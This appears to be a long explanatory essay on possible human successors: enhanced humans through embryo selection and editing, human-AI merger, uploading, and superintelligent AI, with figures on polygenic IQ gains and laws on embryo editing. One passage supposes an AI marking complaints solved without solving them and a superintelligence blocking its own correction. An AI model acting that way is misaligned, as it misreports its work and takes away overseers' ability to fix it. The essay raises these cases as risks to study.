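# Biological enhancement, human-AI merger and whether humans would be surpassed

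## What could follow humanity, and what would being surpassed mean?

Humans have more control than any other species over what happens to the Earth and the animals on it. Some philosophers, engineers and novelists expect a new kind of being, a successor species, to take over that role. The three main candidates are people whose genes have been chosen or changed to make them more capable, people joined to machines, and artificial intelligence (AI) that acts on its own and is not based on human biology.

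The expectation that technology will surpass human intelligence is decades older than today's AI. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) listed four ways this might happen: a computer that "wakes up", a large network that does so together with its users, an interface so intimate that its user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human intellect. He wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Sam Altman's *The Merge* lists much the same possibilities. The hope of surpassing present humans is also central to transhumanism, a movement that wants people to use technology to outgrow their current limits of body and mind. Humanity+'s *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* anticipates people becoming something "no longer accurately described as human". The Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology faults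 the movement for basing its picture of the future on particular, racialised forms of life and thought. That criticism is relevant to any claim that some beings are "more capable", because someone has to choose which capacities count.

### The three routes

Genetic enhancement means choosing or changing genes to raise a trait, such as intelligence, above what it would otherwise be. In an FAQ on transhumanism, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) distinguishes two kinds of gene therapy. Somatic therapy uses a virus to carry new genetic material into the cells of someone already born, whose children do not inherit it. Germ-line therapy changes sperm, eggs or very early embryos, so descendants can inherit the change. Bostrom also counts embryo screening as a germ-line intervention. Its enhancing form is embryo selection, in which a clinic creates several embryos by IVF and implants the one with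 the best genetic prediction. Inheritable changes are the ones that could add up over time, and the physicist Stephen Hawking had them in mind when he warned of "superhumans".

Merger means joining human minds and AI so closely that they act as one agent. People usually have in mind a brain-computer interface (BCI), a device that reads signals from the brain, or writes signals to it, without using muscles or senses. A paralysed person who moves a cursor by trying to move a hand is using one. Hardly anyone would say that this person has merged with the cursor, so a BCI is at most one part of merger. Some writers require much less. Vinge thought that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation was already more intelligent than an unaided human, and could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test.

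Uploading, a different proposal, would run a copy of a person's brain processes on a computer. In Bostrom's description, technicians would first scan the brain finely enough to record how its roughly 100 billion neurons connect, perhaps by cutting it into slices and imaging each one in an electron microscope. They would also need to know the strength of each connection, and probably the levels of hormones and other chemicals that affect many neurons at once. Neuroscientists would have to supply a working model of how each type of neuron turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. A powerful computer would then run the resulting model of the brain, linked to either the outside world or a virtual one. Bostrom also mentions a gradual version, in which implants or simulations replace the neurons one at a time.

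With a brain-computer interface (BCI), the living brain still does the thinking, at its own pace and for its own lifespan. An upload would need no living brain, and its operators could copy it or speed it up. An upload running a thousand times faster than the original brain would have a thousand times as many thoughts in a day. Uploading remains speculative, though, while BCIs already exist.

Autonomous AI is the only candidate that does not start from a human being. The form most relevant to succession is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. Mustafa Suleyman's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) places it beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), the point at which an AI can match human performance at all tasks. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing it for now, describes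 it as outperforming all humans "on essentially all cognitive tasks". *From AGI to ASI* (2026), by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, sets a higher bar, requiring a system to be more capable than large organisations of humans. This is arguably the more useful test here, because countries and electricity grids are run by ministries and companies, and an AI could outthink every individual alive and still be less capable than a well-run institution.

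Superintelligence could differ from human intelligence in speed, quality or both. Vinge and Bostrom both give the example of a dog's mind, which would still lack human insight if it ran a thousand times faster. Similarly, there may be kinds of understanding that no human would reach with any amount of time. Bostrom concedes that the distinction between speed and quality may not be sharp, because a patient person who had enough scrap paper and made no errors could in principle carry out any computation that a computer can. Genewein and colleagues warn against assuming that even a superintelligence could certainly cure ageing, upload brains or rearrange matter at will.

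### Would a successor be a species?

Enhanced humans would almost certainly not be a new species at first, in the textbook sense. Biologists commonly define a species as a group of populations that interbreed with one another and are reproductively isolated from other such groups. The standard illustration, which *Harmonizing hybridization dissonance in conservation* traces to the eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon, compares horses and donkeys with dogs. A horse looks more like a donkey than some breeds of dog look like each other. But horses and donkeys are separate species because their offspring, mules, are infertile, while dogs are one species because even very different breeds have fertile puppies together.

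Biologists disagree about what reproductive isolation means and whether it should define a species. In a survey of evolutionary biologists, *What is reproductive isolation?* found that some use the term for a shortage of healthy hybrids and others for a reduced flow of genes between populations. Barriers to breeding also build up gradually, which has weakened the case for treating species as a special category, according to *Pollination ecotypes and the origin of plant species*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Species* counts over twenty definitions of species in the biological literature. If interbreeding were the only test, most organisms would belong to no species, because most reproduce asexually. Other definitions use shared ancestry or a distinct ecological niche. Researchers who study fossil humans can't observe breeding, so they often rely on ancestry and distinctive anatomy,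 as *Evolution of Homo in the Middle and Late Pleistocene* describes.

The three candidates fit these definitions poorly. Children would not inherit their parents' BCIs, so natural selection could not spread the implants through a population. Parents can pass on edited genes, but edited people could still have children with everybody else unless some barrier arose between them. An AI has no place on the tree of life, because it does not breed but is copied, retrained and replaced by engineers. One could stretch a definition to include AI, since bacteria also multiply without mating, but bacteria descend from other bacteria in an unbroken biological line.

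On the ancestry view, a species is a lineage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that belonging to the human lineage is then all it takes to be human in the biological sense, so reason, sociability and conscience are irrelevant. A woman born to human parents who later replaced half her brain with electronics would still be *Homo sapiens*, while a machine that matched her in every thought would not. We cannot use biology to decide whether she would still be human in the sense that people care about.

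Most writers on succession therefore use "species" loosely, for any kind of being whose abilities and way of life differ enough from those of humans. The futures-studies article *Future Life Forms among Posthumans* discusses cyborgs under the heading "Many New Emerging Species". The Conversation's *Cyborgs v holdout humans* predicts several "posthuman" species alongside a species of holdouts who call themselves the real humans, though it acknowledges that uploading would be a departure from the animal kingdom. This loose usage is harmless as long as nobody draws biological conclusions from it. For example, species that share a niche often compete, sometimes until one dies out, but calling an AI a species does not show that it would compete with people.

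### Surpassed, displaced, replaced

Participants in this debate often confuse three fates. People are surpassed when others outdo them at nearly all the tasks by which people run the world. They are displaced when they are still alive but no longer control their own future. They are replaced when they are gone and other beings have taken their place.

Chess is a small-scale example of humans being surpassed. In 1997 IBM's program Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and no human can now compete with the best programs. People still run the championships, write the rules and decide whether a computer may enter. But chess is only one task, and being surpassed in the full sense means being surpassed at nearly all of them. AI has advanced beyond single games, but unevenly. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* describes systems that beat the smartest humans in some of the hardest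 intellectual contests and still have serious weaknesses. Genewein and colleagues list more recent feats that are impressive but still a long way from running the world, including hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from a single batch of AI runs and the conversion of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks.

India under British rule is an example of displacement. Until 1947 a small corps of foreign officials had final authority over hundreds of millions of people, who went on farming, trading and raising families.

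The Neanderthals are the obvious example of replacement. They died out some 40,000 years ago, and *Homo sapiens* now occupies their lands. But the two groups exchanged genes while they were in contact, and for that reason *Delineating species in the speciation continuum* favours treating them as one species. Even after replacement, part of the old population can survive within the new one, which is roughly what advocates of merger hope for.

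The three fates are distinct, and one need not lead to the next. Kasparov lost his place as the best chess player but none of his freedom. Being surpassed leads to being displaced only if the more capable party wants control, or would take it while pursuing something else, and nothing would stop it. *Cyborgs v holdout humans* offers the Amish as a counterexample, since they are a small farming people who live as they choose within a vastly more powerful society that protects them.

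To conclude that humans displaced from power would also be replaced, we must also assume that their new rulers would be better off without them or would use up what they need to live. Indians outlasted the British Empire, but some other colonised peoples did not survive their conquerors, so subjection alone does not determine whether a people survives.

People can also be displaced without being surpassed at nearly everything. Britain took power in India through advantages in ships, guns, finance and organisation, and by exploiting divisions among Indian rulers, without outdoing Indians at nearly everything. Replacement requires neither being surpassed nor being displaced. Mammals took over from the large dinosaurs after an asteroid struck, without having outwitted or governed them. A population could even choose its own replacement, if everyone decided to upload and nobody had children.

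Several of the writers already mentioned distinguish between these outcomes. Bostrom uses "posthuman" for a being whose basic capacities so far exceed ours that it is no longer clearly human, but he cautions that the word does not imply that no humans are left. The Future of Life Institute lists economic obsolescence, disempowerment and extinction as separate worries. Vinge thought physical extinction was possible but perhaps not the most frightening outcome, given the other ways humans treat animals.

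### Two claims to test

Most arguments that AI will be humanity's successor, and that this would go badly for people, depend on the claims that AI improves faster than any enhanced human can and that whoever is surpassed is then subdued.

The case for the claim about speed begins with Genewein and colleagues' estimate of the growth in "effective compute", the computing power available to AI adjusted for how efficiently software uses it. Computation per dollar has grown about 1.5 times a year for six decades, and spending on hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year over the last decade. Better algorithms contribute a further factor of about 3 each year. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. At that rate, effective compute would grow ten-billionfold in ten years, whereas an embryo selected in 2026 will not be an adult until 2044.

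This contrast compares unlike things, because computing power is not ability. The growth rates are based on measurements, with considerable uncertainty about each factor, but the claim that they will continue is an extrapolation. Genewein and colleagues say that a tenfold rise in effective compute each year might bring exponential growth in what AI can do, linear growth, or anything in between, and that progress might stall before the end of the decade. In an older argument for enhancement, Vinge held that amplifying human intelligence was probably an easier way to reach superhuman ability than pure AI, because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. A merged person might also gain from each improvement in AI, in which case the slow pace of human generations would matter much less.

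Arguments that humans would be subjugated by their successors usually rely on a comparison with animals. Vinge wrote that a superhumanly intelligent machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of "rabbits or robins or chimpanzees". The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this worry the gorilla problem. Strictly read, Vinge's comparison supports less than people often infer from it. Although robins do not command humans, humans mostly leave them alone rather than subjugate them, and sometimes destroy their habitat by cutting down hedges.

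Misalignment would make a more capable AI dangerous rather than merely uncontrolled. An AI is misaligned when it pursues goals that conflict with what its makers or users want, which doesn't require malice or any other feeling. For example, a company might train a system to close as many customer complaints as possible, and the system might learn to mark them as solved without solving them. In a weak system, this is a nuisance that someone notices and fixes. A superintelligent system with the wrong goal might be able to prevent the fix. The mathematician I. J. Good recognized this problem in the 1960s. In a passage that Vinge quotes, he called the first "ultraintelligent machine" the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

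Misalignment is different from misuse. An AI that faithfully helps a dictator is doing what its user wants, but the people he rules may still lose control of their future.

AI could outpace every enhanced human even if people who are surpassed are not generally subdued. Ordinary people might then live somewhat as the Amish do, among neighbours whose affairs they cannot understand. If AI stalls but the surpassed do tend to be subdued, unenhanced people would have most to fear from enhanced ones.

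## How far and how fast could genetic enhancement raise human intelligence?

Companies already rank embryos by predicted intelligence for parents who pay. Choosing the top-ranked embryo from an ordinary IVF batch probably raises a child's expected IQ by a few points. Test-makers scale IQ to an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15 points, so about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. Much larger gains would need techniques that nobody is known to have used to produce a human child.

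### From a polygenic score to a chosen embryo

Some conditions depend on a single gene. For example, people develop sickle cell anaemia when their HBB genes contain a particular mutation (Porneso, 2026, *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*). Intelligence depends on thousands of genetic variants, almost none of which has much effect alone. To predict it from DNA, geneticists use a polygenic score, which adds up the effects of many variants.

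Building a score takes DNA and test results, usually from hundreds of thousands of people. Researchers read several hundred thousand common variants in each person's genome. Everyone carries zero, one or two copies of each variant, and the researchers estimate how much test results rise or fall, on average, with each copy. The score for a new person or an embryo is the sum of these effects over all the copies they carry. If one variant goes with an extra 0.1 of an IQ point per copy, an embryo with two copies gets 0.2 points for it.

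The embryos come from IVF. A doctor collects eggs after hormone treatment, and an embryologist fertilises them. *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk* describes how, five to seven days later, the embryologist removes a few cells from the trophectoderm, the outer layer that will help to form the placenta. A laboratory reads the DNA in those cells, often together with the parents' DNA to help fill in what the tiny sample misses. The company calculates a score for each embryo. The clinic transfers the top-ranked one to the womb and tries the next if no pregnancy follows. The parents are choosing among children they might have had anyway, because nobody changes the embryos' DNA.

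### How many points does the best embryo add?

A simple approximation gives the expected gain over an embryo picked at random:

expected gain = E(n) × 15 × √(v/2)

Here v is the share of the variation in IQ that the score explains, and n is the number of embryos. E(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. E(10) is about 1.54.

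The rest of the formula is the spread of predicted IQ within one family. Among unrelated people, predicted IQ has a standard deviation of 15 × √v points. Full siblings share half their variants on average, which halves the variance among them, so the standard deviation falls to 15 × √(v/2) points.

Choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would raise expected IQ by about 5 points if the score explains 10% of the variation in IQ, and by about 9 if it explains 33%. Embryos from the same parents have about half the population's variance in the score, so the calculation for the first case uses 0.05 instead of 0.10. The square root of 0.05 is 0.224, and multiplying it by IQ's standard deviation of 15 points gives a standard deviation of about 3.4 points among the embryos. The highest of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the gain is about 5 points.

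The table applies the formula to several batch sizes. The start-up Nucleus Genomics claims the 19% figure for its latest score, according to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026). The last column uses the assumption behind the best-known academic estimate, from Shulman and Bostrom's *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014).

| Embryos | v = 0.10 | v = 0.19 | v = 0.33 | v = 0.50 |
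| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 5.4 | 7.1 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 5.2 | 7.1 | 9.4 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 8.4 | 11.6 | 15.3 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 10.9 | 15.0 | 19.7 | 24.3 |

Adding embryos and improving the score both have diminishing returns. Going from ten embryos to a thousand only about doubles the gain. Because v is under a square root, a score must explain four times as much of the variation to double the gain.

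Shulman and Bostrom simulated ten million couples and published the values in the last column for 2, 10, 100 and 1,000 embryos. They relied on earlier research estimating that common variants account for half the variation in adult intelligence, and assumed that the predictor captured all of that half, which no predictor did then or does now. They meant the figures as maximums, and thought one-in-ten selection was perhaps the practical limit, since a typical IVF cycle produced fewer than ten embryos.

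*Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis by the independent researcher Gwern Branwen, gives a lower maximum. The estimate of one half came from only 3,511 people. Branwen pooled it with later estimates and found that common variants could explain about 33% of the variation in test scores, or 44% if the tests were better. With the 33% figure, choosing the best of ten embryos would gain at most 9 points. Rare variants also affect intelligence, so a score based on whole genomes might eventually explain more.

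### Why real gains are smaller

A typical IVF cycle produces about five viable embryos, but the best may not survive freezing and the second-best may fail to implant. The best score of 2016 would have added about 3 points if parents could pick freely from ten embryos. When Branwen added the loss rates of two groups of IVF patients to his model, the expected gain fell to 0.39 points for one group and 0.68 for the other. Today's scores are better, and younger women with more eggs would lose less, but the same kind of loss applies to every figure in the table.

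Branwen then asked whether such a small gain was worth buying for parents already having IVF. He put the cost at $1,500 plus $200 per embryo, in 2016 dollars, and the value of one IQ point at $3,270 to $16,151, based mostly on estimates of its effect on wages. At the low value, parents would lose $358 on average, and at the high value they would gain $6,230. Current prices seem to be much higher. City News Service's *Super babies?* gives $50,000 to $200,000 for a full cycle of sequencing, scoring and selection.

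Scores also predict less well between siblings than in the general population, because they partly reflect social circumstances. Genetically similar people tend to live in the same regions and in similar economic circumstances, as Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* points out. If families of a certain ancestry live near good schools, the variants common among them will seem to raise intelligence even if they don't. Two embryos from the same parents would grow up in the same home, so this part of the prediction is useless for choosing between them. For that reason, *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* stresses testing scores on pairs of siblings.

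Accuracy falls further when the parents' ancestry differs from that of the people in the original data, who have mostly been European. Many variants in a score have no effect themselves but are usually inherited along with nearby variants that do. Which variants are inherited together differs between populations, so a good marker in Norway may be a poor one in Nigeria. *Polygenic risk scores and embryonic screening* concludes that scores work best in populations that match the original sample.

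### What companies claim

Several American companies now sell this service. Stein (2026) reports in *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* that Herasight screens embryos for traits including height, longevity and IQ. Nucleus made the boldest recent claim in September 2026, when its founder, Kian Sadeghi, announced a model that could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points".

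The 14 points are the expected gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. This overstates the gain to parents, because without scores they would implant an average embryo rather than the worst one. The company's whitepaper puts the gain over an average embryo at half the gap, about 7 points with ten embryos and 5 with five. These are the values in the table for v = 0.19. Freedom Bunker compares them with a 2019 estimate in *Cell* of about 3 points with ten embryos and 2.5 with five.

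Nucleus did check its intelligence score the right way, using about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry in the UK Biobank, a British research database. According to its whitepaper, it had built the score on data from about 500,000 people. But the 19% is the share of differences in "latent" ability that the score explains, after correcting for the unreliability of the intelligence test. Branwen describes the Biobank test of verbal-numerical reasoning as 13 multiple-choice questions, with a correlation of 0.65 between one sitting and the next. If Nucleus corrected by that amount, its score explains about 12% of the differences in siblings' actual results, and the gain from choosing among ten embryos is just under 6 points on the test itself. The correction is legitimate, since parents care more about ability than about one short test, but the result then depends on how unreliable the test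 is assumed to be.

*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* estimates a smaller gain. Based on how much genes explain differences in intelligence between siblings, it calculates that selecting from ten embryos with even an optimal predictor would add only about 6 IQ points. Nucleus already claims a larger gain. The choice of measure may account for much of the disagreement, but outside researchers would need to test Nucleus's score on siblings from another database to settle it.

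Even on the company's figures, the score has little room to improve. Nucleus says its score captures about 62% of the common genetic variance in cognitive ability. If that is right, a perfect score of the same kind would explain about 31% of the variance in cognitive ability rather than 19%, which would add only 2 more points when choosing among ten embryos.

An average gain is also a poor guide to how one child will turn out. If parents have two embryos and a genetic score that explains 19% of the differences in intelligence between siblings, the higher-scoring embryo would become the more intelligent adult about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for an embryo chosen at random. Height is easier to predict than intelligence, yet in most large families the child with the highest genetic score for height is not the tallest.

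This distinction was behind a ruling against Nucleus a week before the September launch. The National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's watchdog, recommended that the company stop implying that its service could accurately determine which embryo would be the smartest. It found that the evidence did not show the service could do this for a group of embryos. Nucleus said it would appeal. The ruling doesn't show that the expected gain is zero, because a score can raise the average even if it often fails to find the best embryo.

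Doctors' organisations object to polygenic embryo screening. In December 2025 committees of the American Society for Reproductive Medicine called it "nascent and unproven" and said that clinics should not use it yet. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* cites several other professional societies with the same view. Selecting by genetic score can also conflict with the goal of getting pregnant, because embryologists normally choose the embryo that looks most likely to implant. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening* compared selection by breast cancer score with selection by embryo quality. The embryos chosen by the two methods typically differed by only 10 to 12 points in score ranking, and the study could not determine whether that difference would affect a child's health.

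### Selecting again and again

The number of eggs limits a single round most, and making eggs in the laboratory could remove that limit. Biologists can turn skin or blood cells into stem cells, which can multiply indefinitely and in principle become any cell type, including eggs and sperm. With eggs made this way, a couple could have hundreds of embryos to choose from. For 500 embryos and the accuracy that Nucleus claims, the formula gives about 14 points from one round, nearly a standard deviation.

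Iterated embryo selection would use the same technology to fit several generations of breeding into a few years. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) quotes the procedure from Shulman and Bostrom's paper:

1. Read the DNA of a number of embryos and select those with the best scores.
2. Take stem cells from these embryos and turn them into eggs and sperm, within six months or less.
3. Combine the new eggs and sperm to make new embryos.
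4. Repeat until large genetic changes have accumulated.

Only the final embryos would go into a womb. Repeating the selection helps because one round can only pick a lucky combination of two people's variants. If the programme starts with many donors, the next round can combine the best variants of one couple with those of another, and the gains add up.

Shulman and Bostrom estimated that five rounds of one-in-ten selection would raise IQ by less than 65 points, and ten rounds by less than 130. They gave these as upper limits because each round reduces the variation available to the next. They also kept the generous assumption that the predictor captures half the variation in intelligence. At six months a round, ten rounds would take about five years, plus the time for the resulting child to grow up.

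If anything like this were possible, genetic enhancement would no longer be minor. Only about one person in a billion should have an IQ of 190 or more, if scores follow the bell curve that far. *SRG 4*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarises his view that genetic technologies might produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived. But Shulman and Bostrom thought selection without lab-made eggs and sperm would have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years.

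The steps are at different stages of development. Clinics have selected human embryos by polygenic score for years, and Branwen dates the first birth from this selection to mid-2020. Researchers have made working eggs from mouse stem cells and bred fertile mice from them. In humans, they have made early precursors of eggs and sperm, but no known child has come from a stem-cell egg or sperm. Conception, a company backed by Sam Altman, is trying to make human eggs from blood cells. Nobody appears to have run the full cycle over many rounds in any mammal. The Effective Altruism Forum's encyclopedia entry *iterated embryo selection* identifies making eggs and sperm from stem cells as the main technical obstacle, and gives 2033 as the median forecast on Metaculus, a prediction site, for the first birth from such eggs or sperm.

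Even a working method would have drawbacks for parents. A programme needs many donors to avoid inbreeding, so the children would be less closely related to the couple raising them. Crossing the final embryos with the couple's own cells would restore some kinship but, in Branwen's judgement, undo most of the gain. He guessed that a programme would cost $1 million to $100 million, which it could recover only by using the same selected line for many families. In surveys that the encyclopedia entry cites, 13% to 28% of respondents approved of testing embryos for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom thought public opinion might change after a successful birth, as attitudes to IVF did after 1978.

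### Editing embryos

Gene editing would change variants directly. The best-known tool, CRISPR, uses a short piece of RNA to guide an enzyme to a matching stretch of DNA. The enzyme cuts the DNA there, and the cell alters the sequence when it repairs the cut. Newer versions can change a single letter without cutting through both strands. Any large effect on intelligence would require editing many places at once, which is called multiplex editing.

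Branwen assumed that about five edits to an embryo would be safe and that a typical variant is worth about 0.2 of an IQ point, so editing would add one point at best. He also estimated that as few as one in ten of the variants in a polygenic score might affect intelligence, while the rest merely lie near those that do. Editing the rest would achieve nothing, so the expected gain could be as low as a tenth of a point. Embryo selection avoids this problem because a reliable marker is enough for choosing between embryos. These estimates are several years old, and the limit on safe edits could rise, but a gain of 15 points would still take 75 correct edits of that size.

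Multiplex editing has gone much further in animals. The company eGenesis has bred pigs with 69 edits to supply kidneys for transplant. Most of those edits disable copies of the same viral sequence, so one guide RNA can target them all. Edits for intelligence would need a different guide for almost every site. The pigs were also cloned from edited cells, which the company could examine before making any animal. An embryologist who edits a human embryo directly can't test every cell without destroying the embryo.

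Only simple edits to human embryos have led to births. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR, trying to disable one gene to make them resistant to HIV. He went to prison for three years. No one is known to have produced a child with edits meant to raise intelligence.

Start-ups are trying to revive embryo editing, and their public statements focus on disease. Origin Genomics, in New York, takes stem cells from embryos donated by families with serious inherited disorders and tests which editing tools might correct the mutations. In NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026), its chief executive, Cathy Tie, called one experiment "the very first step." Preventive, in San Francisco, does similar work. Tie's earlier company, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 after a dispute between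 its founders, according to Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance*.

Some of the people around these companies want to make people smarter and stronger as well as prevent disease. Undark reported clear interest in both aims at a meeting of about 100 people near Berkeley in June 2025. Raising intelligence is much harder than preventing a disease like Tay-Sachs. Correcting one mutation could spare a child from that disease, but a similar edit for intelligence would have an effect too small to notice.

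### The law

NPR reports that it is illegal in the United States to make babies from edited embryos. Congress enforces this through a clause in its spending legislation that bars the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to try it. No federal law bans companies from scoring embryos for intelligence. Live Science reports that there is no agreed standard for how accurate a score must be before a company may sell it, and that few rules require companies to disclose the research they rely on.

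Britain is stricter about selection. Its clinics may test embryos only for serious conditions that the fertility regulator has approved, so they can't select for intelligence. They also may not implant edited embryos. Germany makes germ-line editing a crime and allows embryo testing only when there is a high risk of serious hereditary disease, miscarriage or stillbirth. China had no specific criminal law against implanting edited embryos when He Jiankui did his experiment, and a court convicted him of practising medicine illegally. China added such a law in 2021.

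### Would the scores still work at the extremes?

A gain of 5 or 10 IQ points would stay well within the range of people geneticists have studied, but a gain of 100 would not. A polygenic score is a linear model, in which a favourable variant adds the same amount however many others a person has. This works reasonably well for ordinary people, who all have a mixture of favourable and unfavourable variants, but nobody has observed a person with nearly all the favourable ones. Variants that help separately might do nothing together, or do harm. The IQ scale is also no guide at that level, because test-makers define it by comparison with other people, and there would be nobody to compare with someone at 230.

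Genetic enhancement could also have side effects, because one gene often affects several traits. A variant that raises intelligence might also affect fertility, mood or disease risk, and combining thousands of such variants could turn small side effects into large ones.

How serious this is depends on why people still differ in these variants, given that natural selection has presumably favoured intelligence for a very long time. If most of the unfavourable variants are slightly harmful mutations that selection has not yet removed, replacing them should be fairly safe and might improve health too. Bostrom calls this kind of intervention genetic "spell-checking". But some of the variants may have survived because they benefit other traits, and an embryo without them would lose that benefit. Geneticists do not know how many variants are of each kind well enough to predict what would happen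 after ten rounds of selection.

Branwen thinks the side effects would mostly be good. In genetic studies, variants linked to higher intelligence tend to go with better health and longer life. They also go, weakly, with autism, and he recommends selecting on many traits at once to catch such exceptions. Like the scores themselves, these correlations come from people in the ordinary range.

The best reply to the worry about extremes comes from selective breeding. Farmers have bred herds of cows that give far more milk than any natural outlier did. In a comment on *Super-Intelligent Humans Are Coming*, Branwen asks how far diminishing returns have set in for milk, meat, growth rate or the oil content of crops. He argues that thousands of variants influence intelligence and no one has come close to having all the good ones, so the upper limit may be far above any living person. The breeding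 results are good evidence that a trait built from many small effects can move well outside its natural range without the straight-line model immediately failing.

Animal breeding is weaker evidence that people produced by iterated embryo selection would be healthy. The fertility of dairy cows fell as breeders pushed up milk yield, and hens selected for laying the most eggs in a shared cage can be the ones that bully their neighbours. Breeders noticed these faults because they raised and measured the animals, and they then changed what they selected for. Iterated embryo selection would not allow such corrections between generations, because none of the intermediate embryos would become a person.

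The score would also become less accurate with each round, because reproduction shuffles the genome and separates some markers from the variants they stand for. Branwen considers this unimportant for ordinary selection, because researchers will publish updated scores long before it matters. But a laboratory running ten rounds in five years would have no adults from its own line to use in updating the score. It could stop after every two or three rounds, bring some embryos to birth and see how the children develop, but each check would take most of a childhood.

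## Could enhanced people become a separate species and leave others behind?

Stephen Hawking had once recommended genetic enhancement as a way to keep up with computers, but he came to fear the people it would produce. In his last book, published in October 2018, seven months after his death, he expected scientists to learn within this century how to modify "both intelligence and instincts such as aggression", as Reisinger reported in *'Self-Designed Evolution.' Stephen Hawking Feared the Rise of Genetically Modified Superhumans* (2018). He thought that some people would break any laws against it to gain better memory, resistance to disease or longer life, and that unimproved humans would be unable to compete with these "superhumans". "Presumably, they will die out, or become unimportant," he wrote, in a passage reprinted in Live Science's *Stephen Hawking Said 'Superhumans' Will Replace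 Us. Was He Right?* Dying out would mean being replaced, while becoming unimportant might mean being displaced, or merely being surpassed by people who still respect everyone else's rights.

The biologist Lee Silver described a slower version in his 1997 book *Remaking Eden*. In his story, set in Washington in 2350, everyone belongs to one of two classes, the Naturals and the gene-enriched "GenRich". These classes cut across the old racial lines, according to Times Higher Education's *It's not the meek who will inherit*. In an extract in Prospect's *Two tiers for the future*, sociologists find that 90% of the few couples who have married across the divide are infertile. Silver's narrator expects two separate species by the end of the third millennium.

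The bioethicists George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi thought that such a split could end in genocide. They predicted in 2002, in a passage Bostrom quotes in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005), that a new species would probably see ordinary humans as "inferior, even savages, and fit for slavery or slaughter". Ordinary humans might expect this and attack first. They wanted governments to treat human cloning and all inheritable genetic changes as crimes against humanity. Annas and Andrews also held that membership of the human species is "central to the meaning and enforcement of human rights", a claim that IEET's *Humanism for personhood* quotes and disputes.

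### What it would take to split the species

New species usually form slowly. *Hybrid speciation might be rare* (Why Evolution Is True, 2016) explains that a population first splits into groups that live apart. Natural selection and chance then change the groups' genes in different ways, until their members can no longer have fertile children together even if they meet again.

Becoming a separate species takes far longer than Silver's story allows. *Creating Superhumans, Disrupting Human Nature* (Kornienko, 2025) reports that the ancestors of modern humans and Neanderthals separated about 500,000 years ago, yet the two groups still had some fertile children together when they met about 100,000 years ago and again about 50,000 years ago. If a generation lasts 27 years, they had been apart for about 15,000 generations by the first of those meetings, compared with the 37 generations in a thousand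 years.

Enhancement would also change very little of the genome. Kornienko notes that two random people differ at about 3 million positions in their DNA, and that a person and a Neanderthal would differ at about three times as many. Even 10,000 edits would amount to only a third of one per cent of the usual difference between two people. Embryo selection would add no new variants. Fertile people already carry the existing variants in many different combinations, so there is little reason to think a couple would be infertile because one of them had unusually many favourable ones.

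Groups that live side by side diverge even less, because the children of mixed couples carry variants from one group into the other. The geneticist Sewall Wright worked out how little mixing this takes. In his simplest model,

F = 1/(4M + 1)

where M is the number of parents a group takes in from outside in each generation. F measures how far chance has pushed the groups apart in the long run, from 0 if they have the same mixture of variants to 1 if they share none. A single outsider per generation keeps F down to 0.2. Suppose that in an enhanced class of a million people, one in a thousand had children with an unenhanced partner, and the children stayed in the class. M would be about 1,000 and F about 0.00025. The figure for populations from different continents today is around 0.1, and their members have children together without difficulty.

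Wright's formula applies only to variants that nobody selects for or against. Enhanced parents could keep the variants they prefer common by paying for them in every generation, so a difference in ability could survive some intermarriage. But a variant that made mixed couples infertile would tend to disappear with intermarriage, because carriers who married outside their group would have fewer children.

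A class that never had children with outsiders would escape this, but even brutal segregation has failed to prevent mixing. Many American states banned marriage between black and white people for generations, yet African Americans today have on average roughly 20 to 25 percent European ancestry, much of it from the rape of enslaved women.

Some animal populations have separated surprisingly fast. Pray's *Debate Continues Over Partial Reproductive Isolation* describes two populations of sockeye salmon that became partly isolated in about 13 generations. In humans that would take about 350 years, which happens to match Silver's date. But the salmon lived in different habitats, one population in a river and the other in a lake. Kornienko describes a faster case in the Galápagos, where finches from one island bred with the local finches on another. Their offspring had much larger beaks, did not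 attract the locals and within two generations bred only with one another. Enhanced people might likewise lose interest in unenhanced partners, though Kornienko doubts that all of them would.

Engineers could try to create a reproductive barrier on purpose, as biologists have done in other organisms. *Design and Construction of "Synthetic Species"* reports engineered reproductive isolation between populations of fruit flies, and Williams, in *How to Make a New Species*, describes yeast in which scientists changed a mating signal and the receptor that detects it. Kornienko suggests that in humans an engineer might alter the genes that let sperm and egg recognise each other, or rearrange chromosomes so drastically that a mixed embryo could not develop. Neither change would benefit the child, who would lose most possible partners and might have health problems. Kornienko concludes that only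 a totalitarian government with control over reproduction could create a superhuman species.

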